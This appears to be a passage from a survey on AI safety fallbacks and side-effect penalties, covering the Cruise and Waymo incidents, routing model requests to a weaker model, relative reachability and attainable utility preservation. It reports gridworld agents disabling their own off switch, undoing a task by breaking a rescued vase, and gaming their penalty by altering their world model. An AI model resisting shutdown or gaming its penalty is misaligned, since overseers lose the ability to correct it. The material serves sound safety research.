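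A second fallback limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, the software detected the abnormal motion, and the car slowed to a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This fallback didn't recognise a person either, and the car took about three seconds to stop after it activated. But the fallback used a signal that didn't depend on the failed pedestrian tracking.

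Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless units and updated the collision detection. It said the car would have stayed stationary with the update. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault beforehand. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash that might seriously injure someone could recur on average once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Cruise had driven over five million miles before the accident, according to an investigation report it released (2024). Even at one such crash per 10 million miles, the chance of driving five million miles without one is about 61%.

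### Waymo: waiting for confirmation

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a more conservative default, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian waits for remote confirmation before moving. Waymo's robotaxis already waited for confirmation in a different situation, and in December 2025 that waiting caused a problem.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting a few seconds at a junction causes little trouble, and the check may prevent the car from driving into crossing traffic.

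On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports few problems at unlit traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve it. The total includes stops due to ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it overstates how often the confirmation rule caused a stop. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

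The city reported problems that these figures leave out. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. The city cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that they probably miss many incidents.

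The fallback depended on a shared pool of remote workers, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. Suppose the workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes. Tests with one car, or with an outage small enough to keep demand below 100 requests a minute, would show almost no delay.

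Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area request confirmation less often and make more decisions on their own, which relieves the bottleneck. To check that this change is safe, Waymo would need to compare collisions and near misses at dark signals before and after it.

### Refusing a request or passing it to a weaker model

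Stopping can cause harm in software too. An agent moving customer records between two databases might delete the originals before writing the copies. If a monitor halts it between those steps, the halt causes the records to be lost. A safer fallback would finish the transfer or restore the originals, and someone has to build that ability before the agent starts.

For a model that answers questions, the usual fallback is to refuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards instead sent some requests to a weaker model, as the announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes. This resembles Simplex, with the safeguards as the decision module and the weaker model as the backup. But a Simplex backup is proven to keep the system safe, while a weaker model reduces risk mainly because it is less able to help with something dangerous. If it can still do the dangerous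 task, perhaps after several attempts, sending it the request does little to reduce the risk.

The number of good answers lost to the fallback depends on how often the safeguards divert harmless requests and how much worse the answers are when they do. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the safeguards divert 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, they divert 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the diverted requests are harmless. If the strong model would have answered 90% of those harmless requests well and the weaker model answers 80% well, the fallback loses about 1,000 good answers, while refusing them all would lose about 9,000.

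Refusing also blocks more of the dangerous requests. If the weaker model gives usable help with a fifth of them, diverting blocks 76, while refusing blocks 95. Whether those 19 cases outweigh 8,000 good answers depends on how much harm each could do. All these rates are made up, and a developer would have to measure the real ones separately for each kind of request, because an average over all users could hide a much higher error rate among, say, security engineers.

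### When a flawed fallback is better than none

A fallback may prevent more harm than it causes. The delivery robot's imperfect backup kept even the badly trained network within the 1 m limit, which the network broke when it drove alone. The wheel-slip response in the Cruise crash was slow and didn't identify the danger, but it probably shortened the dragging. Judging a fallback only by its failures leaves out the accidents it prevented, which are harder to count.

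A fair comparison therefore covers every situation that triggers the fallback. Suppose that after 1,000 collisions, cars that stay put suffer ten further crashes, while cars that pull over suffer two and drag one person. Pulling over causes fewer incidents, though one dragging may be worse than several minor crashes. Having the car pull over only when it can confirm that nobody is underneath could work better than either. Cruise's review of driving data and simulations estimated how often its default would cause this kind of harm. A full comparison would also need to estimate how many second collisions the default prevented.

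It would help to know how often a Waymo remote worker's answer changed what the car did. If workers nearly always approve the car's plan, the check adds delay and little safety, but if they often correct it, reducing requests could be dangerous. The car ended up driving on in 96% of stops, but a worker may have helped before it moved, so this figure doesn't show how often workers changed the car's plan. Waymo notes that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the help was necessary.

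Engineers can collect much of this evidence without exposing anyone to extra risk. They can record each situation that triggered the fallback and simulate it with the fallback disabled, or with a different one. In simulation, they can also disable a shared sensor or trigger the fallback in every car at once. The results would apply only to the main controller tested, and a team that trusts its fallback may later accept a worse main controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn against this because they intend run-time protection to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

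## Measuring side effects against a starting state or an inactive agent

A reward for carrying a box across a room usually includes no penalty for breaking a vase in the way. An agent trained on that reward will break the vase if this saves a step. Such damage is a side effect, an unnecessary change that the reward doesn't account for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives another example, an agent that deletes harmless files while removing a computer virus. A designer could list everything the agent must leave alone, but anything missing from the list would be unprotected.

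Impact measures penalise changes in general, so that the designer doesn't need a complete list of side effects to avoid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baseline they use to measure impact from a baseline used to judge performance. An agent can stay close to the baseline state used to measure impact and still do its task badly.

### The general penalty

At each step the agent receives

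r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures the deviation between them, and β is the weight on the penalty. This is the step-by-step form of the V − μP given earlier.

Krakovna and her co-authors prefer a penalty to a strict rule because some tasks require irreversible actions. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't walk through a vase just to save a step.

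The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The baseline determines which changes are penalized, and the deviation measure determines how heavily. Some methods do not compare states. *Learning to Undo* (2025), for example, estimates how reversible each action is and subtracts a larger penalty when the estimate is lower.

### Relative reachability

A simple way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In one of the test grids, the agent has to push a box out of its way. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the box remains movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the original arrangement. Both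 routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the short one.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what the agent can still reach with what it could have reached from the baseline state. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all states s and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. It equals the expected value of γ_r^N under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ_r is a discount factor. Without discounting (γ_r = 1), R is the probability of ever getting there, which in a world without chance is either 1 or 0.

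Suppose there are ten states. The baseline state can reach eight of them, and the agent's state can reach only five of those eight. Three states are lost, so the undiscounted penalty is 3/10 = 0.3. If the agent's state can also reach the two states that the baseline state can't, the penalty is still 0.3, because gains don't count. A version that uses absolute differences would count the gains too, giving 0.5.

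Discounting adds a small penalty for delay. With γ_r = 0.99, if a state is two steps from the baseline state and five from the agent's, it adds (0.980 − 0.951)/10, or about 0.003, to the penalty. It would add nearly 0.1 if the agent could no longer reach it.

Penalizing only losses lets the agent improve the world without penalty, but it also lets the agent gain options that it should not have. In one test with an inactive agent as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for absolute differences left it alone.

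Relative reachability solves the box problem, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable than a box that can still move. But the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room contains many vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else can change. Breaking one vase halves the number of reachable states, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking a tenth raises it only from 0.998 to 0.999. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the next one.

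The formula also gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest learning different weights from human feedback. They add that calculating reachability between all pairs of states is feasible only in worlds about as simple as their grids.

An agent can lose options without breaking anything. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in simulated worlds where just reading something can permanently rule out a change the agent needs to make.

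### The starting state and interference

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The designer only has to record it, and it works well if the agent is the only cause of change. Otherwise, it also penalizes the agent for changes caused by people and nature, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes when it rejects this baseline.

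Krakovna and her co-authors illustrate the problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten, every state with an uneaten dish is unreachable. Suppose these make up 40% of all states and β is 10. The agent then loses 4 points at every later step, even though it didn't cause the person to eat. It can avoid most of this penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behaviour called interference.

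*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an incentive to interfere. The definition removes the task reward, so the agent earns only the reward the designer added to discourage side effects. If any policy then earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

Their own method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. To see how easily this causes interference, consider a world with two states, "food on the table" and "food eaten". By default the first turns into the second, and there is no way back. The agent gains by preventing the meal whenever

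F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1),

where F(0) is the probability that the future task requires the uneaten food and F(1) the probability that it requires the food to be gone. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to take the food away unless the second kind of task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed the default policy since the start. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the copy needs n′, the agent's reward for that task is γ^max(n, n′), which is at most γ^n′. In a deterministic environment, the agent gets exactly γ^n′ by following the default policy, so no other policy can get more reward, and the incentive to interfere is gone. In such an environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

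In the sushi test, the agent interfered in every episode without the comparison and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, the comparison reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The comparison did not change the number of ordinary side effects in the other tests, but nothing in those grids moved unless the agent moved it, so the result is weak evidence about environments where other things move.

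The proof also doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a person walks through a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the baseline is an average over what might happen, an agent that does nothing has an expected undiscounted loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on tasks that need the vase, because the vase sometimes breaks in the real run but survives in the imagined one. An agent that guards the vase loses nothing, so it has a reason to get in the person's way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same chance events in both runs, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but they don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

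### An agent that was never switched on

The imaginary copy is one version of the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an earlier version in which the AI never turns on. The starting signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, and the baseline is the world the AI expects if the signal fails. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running, because people might react to its existence. Even then, the owners of an AI that failed to start would probably try again, so the baseline world could soon contain a working AI unless the designer rules this out. Later papers mostly use an agent that is present but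 takes a "do nothing" action at every step. This is easier to simulate, but it leaves out any effect of the agent's presence.

Either way, the penalty can miss serious harm when doing nothing is unsafe, as it is when driving at speed. An inactive agent would soon crash the car, so a crash in the real world counts as no change from the baseline.

The AI Alignment Forum article *low impact* describes a further problem, which it credits to Armstrong. Suppose two AI systems share a task, and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each measures its own impact by comparing the real world with one in which the other does all the work, so both find an impact close to zero, however much they change the world together.

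### Doing the task and then undoing it

The inaction baseline also creates a new incentive, called offsetting. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the object on the conveyor belt is a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off and should then leave it alone. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for the rest of the run.

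Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step of this deviation. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining 19 steps of a 20-step run, it loses 38 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks four steps after the rescue, it loses only about 8. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so it scores higher by destroying the vase it just saved. In a more extreme example from the Alignment Forum article, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

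The deviation measure affects whether this happens. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalise the rescue, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one. With discounting, those states count as less reachable because they take longer to reach, so the rescue incurs a small penalty and the agent gains by undoing it. The undiscounted version avoids offsetting here, but it also ignores any damage the agent could repair, even if the agent never repairs it.

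Some offsetting is useful. Suppose an agent has to go to a shop, and the wind will blow over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. In the inaction world, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact, so the agent reduces its penalty by closing the door behind it. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives a similar example of a car that has sped up and is heading for a pedestrian at a red light. Hitting the pedestrian is a large change compared with a world in which the car never moved, so the agent has a reason to brake.

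Whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. An intact vase is the purpose of the rescue, so the agent shouldn't undo it. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so closing it is harmless and prevents damage. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise inaction baseline, which uses what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step only, discourages both.

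Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer could give 3 points for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 points once. This exceeds the 2-point penalty, so the agent leaves the vase alone. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in the states that earn the reward. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

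Vika also suggests restarting the inaction world from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the imaginary agent would also begin with a safe vase. This works only if rewards are rare and come when part of the task is complete.

A designer could instead exempt every consequence of the finished task from the penalty. The Alignment Forum article shows why this allows too much, using the task of painting all cars pink. The exemption should cover people noticing the new colour. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, the exemption also covers their spread. To allow people to notice the colour but forbid the machines from spreading, someone has to specify which consequences are acceptable, and a general penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

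Harmful offsetting gets worse the longer an agent waits to undo a change. Undoing a change after a minute may cause little trouble, but *Low impact agency* points out that people make decisions based on changes that happened long ago. If an agent built a bridge and a town grew up around it, removing the bridge would bring the world closer to the inaction baseline in one respect but do great harm.

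### Modelling a world that never happened

The starting state can be recorded, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has to calculate it. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. In 2020 they let it learn this from experience and assume that nothing changes in any state where it had not yet tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as an exact model in their gridworlds, but the assumption would usually be false in a busy street.

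A good predictive model is not enough either. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in an unknown current. A standard model, trained on what happened after each action, predicts where the boat ends up on average over all currents. The paper proves that such a model cannot by itself determine where this boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the more general point that two plausible simulations don't isolate the effect of a decision if hidden background conditions differ between them.

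In an impact measure, this error again gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose eastward and westward currents are equally common, and today's current carries the boat east at 1 metre per second. If the agent does nothing for a minute, the boat ends up 60 metres east of the average prediction. The agent is penalised for a drift it did not cause, and it could have reduced the penalty by steering against the current.

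*Counterfactual World Models* addresses this by starting from the observed outcome and adding only the difference that the model predicts between the two actions. Here both actions are "do nothing", so the difference and the penalty are both zero. The method assumes that changing the action shifts the outcome by about the same amount regardless of the current, which is only approximately true.

An inaction baseline needs such a correction at every step since the start, and the observations become less useful as the real and imagined histories diverge. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues show this for a widely used method of reconstructing alternative histories in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Suppose a patient's blood sugar unexpectedly rises after a dose of insulin. The rise is evidence of how the same patient would have responded to a slightly different dose.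 But once the real and imagined patients have no possible next states in common, the observation no longer affects the prediction, and the method returns an ordinary prediction for an average patient.

Kazemi and colleagues solve this by considering only alternative histories that the observations still inform. This suits a doctor who wants to know which other treatment might have worked better, because there are many alternatives to choose from, but not an inaction baseline, which requires one particular history, however far it has diverged from the real one.

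In chaotic systems, even a trivial action makes the world diverge from the one in which the agent does nothing. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A direct comparison with the inaction world then shows a different government. If every action causes changes of this size, the penalty is about the same for all actions and no longer favours careful ones.

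Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities instead of single histories. They describe the world by a huge number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, they compare its probability with the AI on and with it off, and one of their penalties is the largest difference they find. If the AI can't tell which way breakfast will push the vote, Alice's chance is 50% in both cases and the penalty is zero.

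This makes the penalty depend on what the AI can predict. The Alignment Forum article asks whether an AI could then release poisons as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. An AI with better predictions may do nothing, because it foresees large consequences of every small act. *Low impact agency* adds that an agent that calculates the penalty with its own model could lower the penalty by changing that model instead of its behaviour.

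### Choosing the weight

The usual way to choose β is to start with a weight so large that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan that earns 6 points with a deviation of 0.2, or follow a reckless plan that earns 10 with a deviation of 0.5. It does nothing when β is above 30, chooses the careful plan when β is between about 13 and 30, and chooses the reckless plan when β is lower. If the careful plan had a deviation of 0.35 instead, the agent would do nothing when β is above 20 and choose the reckless plan when it is below. No value of β would make it choose the careful plan, even though that plan still does less damage, because the reckless plan earns more points per unit of deviation.

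In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a measure of what the designers really wanted, which was hidden from the agent. As with the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a user without such a measure can't choose the weight this way.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the trade-off between helping and avoiding harm among language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less.

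A fixed weight puts no limit on how often such harm occurs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead raise the weight after each observed violation and lower it otherwise, and they prove that this bounds the long-run violation rate.

### Small penalties and serious harm

A low measured deviation shows that an agent is safe only if the measure reflects everything that matters. An undiscounted relative reachability of 0.3 means that the agent has lost access to the equivalent of three states in ten, but it doesn't show which states were lost. *Low impact agency* notes that a powerful agent can take drastic actions and still keep its own ability to reach other states, which is the only thing relative reachability measures.

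Physical measures have the same weakness. The same review describes an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives a more ordinary example, a chemical plant whose AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen a day, and another makes the same amount of product but releases 1 tonne of poison. The AI prefers the second reaction at every positive penalty weight, because it releases a tenth as much waste. Raising the penalty weight stops the poison only when the weight is high enough to make the AI shut down the plant.

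## Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step

The inaction baseline rewards offsetting because it keeps penalizing the agent for a change long after the agent made it. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids these repeated penalties by comparing the state after each action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent's earlier actions are common to both branches, so they cancel out.

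In the conveyor-belt test, the agent is now penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects its 50 points. At the next step, the vase is safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it alone adds no penalty and putting it back would not reduce the earlier one. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person eats it in both branches.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They note that it accounts for how people and other processes respond to the agent. In the earlier bridge example, the baseline includes the town, so the agent gains nothing by removing the bridge.

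### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues combined the stepwise baseline with a new measure of deviation, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the agent's task. Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent could earn on goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. If ∅ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

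P(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ the weight on the penalty. The division turns the penalty into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent can push a crate into a corner or step around it. The values are invented.

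| Goal | Value after no-op | Value after pushing the crate | Value after an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | – | 6 | 0.3 |

The no-op values add up to 20, so the scaled penalty is 6/20 = 0.3 for pushing the crate and 0.015 for the ordinary step. With λ = 0.67, the weight used in the experiments, these penalties lower the agent's reward by 0.2 and 0.01. If going around the crate takes two extra steps, the detour adds 0.02 in penalties and slightly delays the reward, so the agent goes around.

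The increase on goal 3 adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss would. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In the experiments, each goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The experiments used 30 goals by default, but five were enough to protect the crate. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to reach, so even a small random set is likely to include some of those goals.

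### The baselines compared in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of AUP on five small grids, each designed to provoke one kind of bad behaviour. The grids with a crate and with a person test for ordinary side effects. The grid with an off-switch tests whether the agent allows correction, the one with a vase tests for offsetting, and the one with a pallet moving towards a person tests for interference. "Simulated forward" in the table means that the agent predicts several further steps of both branches before comparing them.

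| Penalty | Corners the crate | Bumps into the person | Disables its off-switch | Puts the rescued vase back | Stops the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, inaction since the start | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, stepwise, not simulated forward | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise, simulated forward | No | No | No | No | No |
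| The same, but counting only losses | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent without a penalty neither put the vase back nor stopped the pallet, so the penalties caused both behaviours, and the choice of baseline determined which one appeared. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. They therefore attribute AUP's advantage here to those two choices rather than to its auxiliary goals.

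Krakovna and colleagues' experiments on stepwise relative reachability support this. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and AUP passed their sushi, vase and box tests. However, Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled its off switch, while the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments left it alone under every penalty tested with a starting-state baseline. Whether an agent disables its off switch therefore depends on implementation details as well as on the baseline.

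All these grids are tiny, and every version of AUP in the table that simulated the future had a perfect model of its grid. The tests show which incentives a penalty creates, but they are little evidence of how well an agent could calculate the penalty in a realistic environment.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a much larger test, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die or stay stable depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but green cells do not affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

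These levels have billions of possible states, so the agent can't learn a value for each one. It first explored at random, and a neural network compressed each observation into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same method (PPO) without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
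|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have helped the agent learn, but they did not establish the cause. They were also surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not help, since more goals had reduced side effects in the small grids.

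They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the cell-removal task and the task with more green cells, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. Nothing in those two tasks changes by itself, so the starting state is a suitable baseline. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

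In the main experiments, the agents played the same levels in training and testing. A separate experiment gave the agent a new level in every episode, and even the worst AUP setting had fewer side effects than training without a penalty. The penalty weight λ, which rose gradually to 0.1 during training, had to be chosen carefully. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values still made it stop moving.

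In 2026, Overman and Bayati tested a fixed weight against their method of adjusting it after each observed violation. Their agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and they counted harm as the number of animals in the cells it entered. In one 70-step run per season, harm was 88 in summer and 19 in winter with the fixed weight, and 61 and 55 with the adjusted weight. The agent with the adjusted weight explored nearly twice as many cells in winter, but its total harm over both seasons was slightly higher, at 116 compared with 107. This result favours adjustment only if the extra exploration is worth the extra harm.

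### Effects that appear later

A one-step comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. Once the vase is falling, it will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the breakage counts as part of the baseline in later comparisons.

AUP accounts for later effects to some extent, because its Q-values are long-run returns. But these are calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which can hide an effect. In the off-switch test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Take an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because an agent with this goal would disable the switch one step later. The penalty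 before scaling is therefore only 1, although the actual choice is between staying on and shutting down, whose returns differ by 250.

Simulating both branches forward corrects this. In one branch the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing throughout. By the end, the agent is still on in the first branch and off in the second, so the comparison includes the full effect of disabling the switch.

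Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ each step. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0. An action that breaks the vase after k steps has a deviation of γ^k. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.98 for a delay of two steps but only 0.13 for a delay of 200, so the agent receives only a small penalty for damage that develops slowly.

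Forward simulation can also predict harm that would never happen. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation, the agent does nothing after jumping, so it can't prepare to land. The regularizer then penalizes the real agent for a bad landing that it would have avoided. The paper suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction.

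### Harm that the agent should undo

The stepwise baseline removes useful offsetting along with the harmful kind. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues show this using the agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Forward simulation predicts that the wind will break the vase, so the agent receives a penalty for the breakage when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

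The incentive is worse with AUP, which also penalizes closing the door, because saving the vase is a change from what would follow from doing nothing. If opening the door incurs a 5-point penalty for the broken vase, closing it adds about another 5, so the agent's total penalty is 5 points if it lets the vase break and about 10 if it saves the vase. If only losses count, closing the door adds no penalty, but the agent still won't do it if that takes an extra step.

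Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task, which brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt. *Low impact agency* discusses a compromise in which the agent plans several steps ahead and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same steps. A plan that opens and then closes the door has little impact by the end, so the agent has a reason to close it. The comparison restarts after that period, so the agent no longer gains by undoing changes that people have come to rely on. Harmful offsetting is still possible within the period, and the comparison misses effects that appear later.

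### Small changes that add up

Because the baseline restarts at every step, each change the agent makes becomes part of the next baseline. Suppose every action earns 0.01 points and reduces the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal by 1% of its current level. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.0067, so each action is worth taking. After 100 such actions, the agent has lost 63% of its original ability, but the penalty for the hundredth action is no larger than for the first.

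If the baseline were inaction since the start, the agent would be penalized at every step for the whole accumulated loss. At the second step the penalty would be 0.013, already more than the action's reward.

The stepwise penalties for the 100 actions total 0.67 points, more than the roughly 0.42 points for a single action that caused the same 63% loss. The danger is that each penalty is too small to stop the agent. For example, a rule that approved every action with a scaled penalty below 0.02 would approve all 100.

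The SafeLife results are somewhat reassuring. The side-effect score there covers a whole episode, and AUP reduced it on all four tasks even though AUP penalised only one step at a time. But the penalty put no limit on the total damage, and on one task about three quarters of the damage remained.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The no-op is usually harmless for a robot standing in a room, but it causes a crash if the agent is driving on a winding road. The agent then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

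An AUP agent may even be penalized for steering. Suppose its values on the auxiliary goals add up to 20 if it keeps the car on the road and 1 after a crash. Forward simulation of the no-op ends in a crash, so each steering correction changes the total by 19. Dividing by 20 and multiplying by 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.64. Two corrections bring the total penalty above a task reward of 1, so the agent could do better by letting the car leave the road.

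This problem would mostly disappear without forward simulation, because a driver who does nothing for a tenth of a second can usually still steer afterwards. But the agent would then miss delayed effects. The longer the simulation of inaction runs, the more important it is that inaction is safe.

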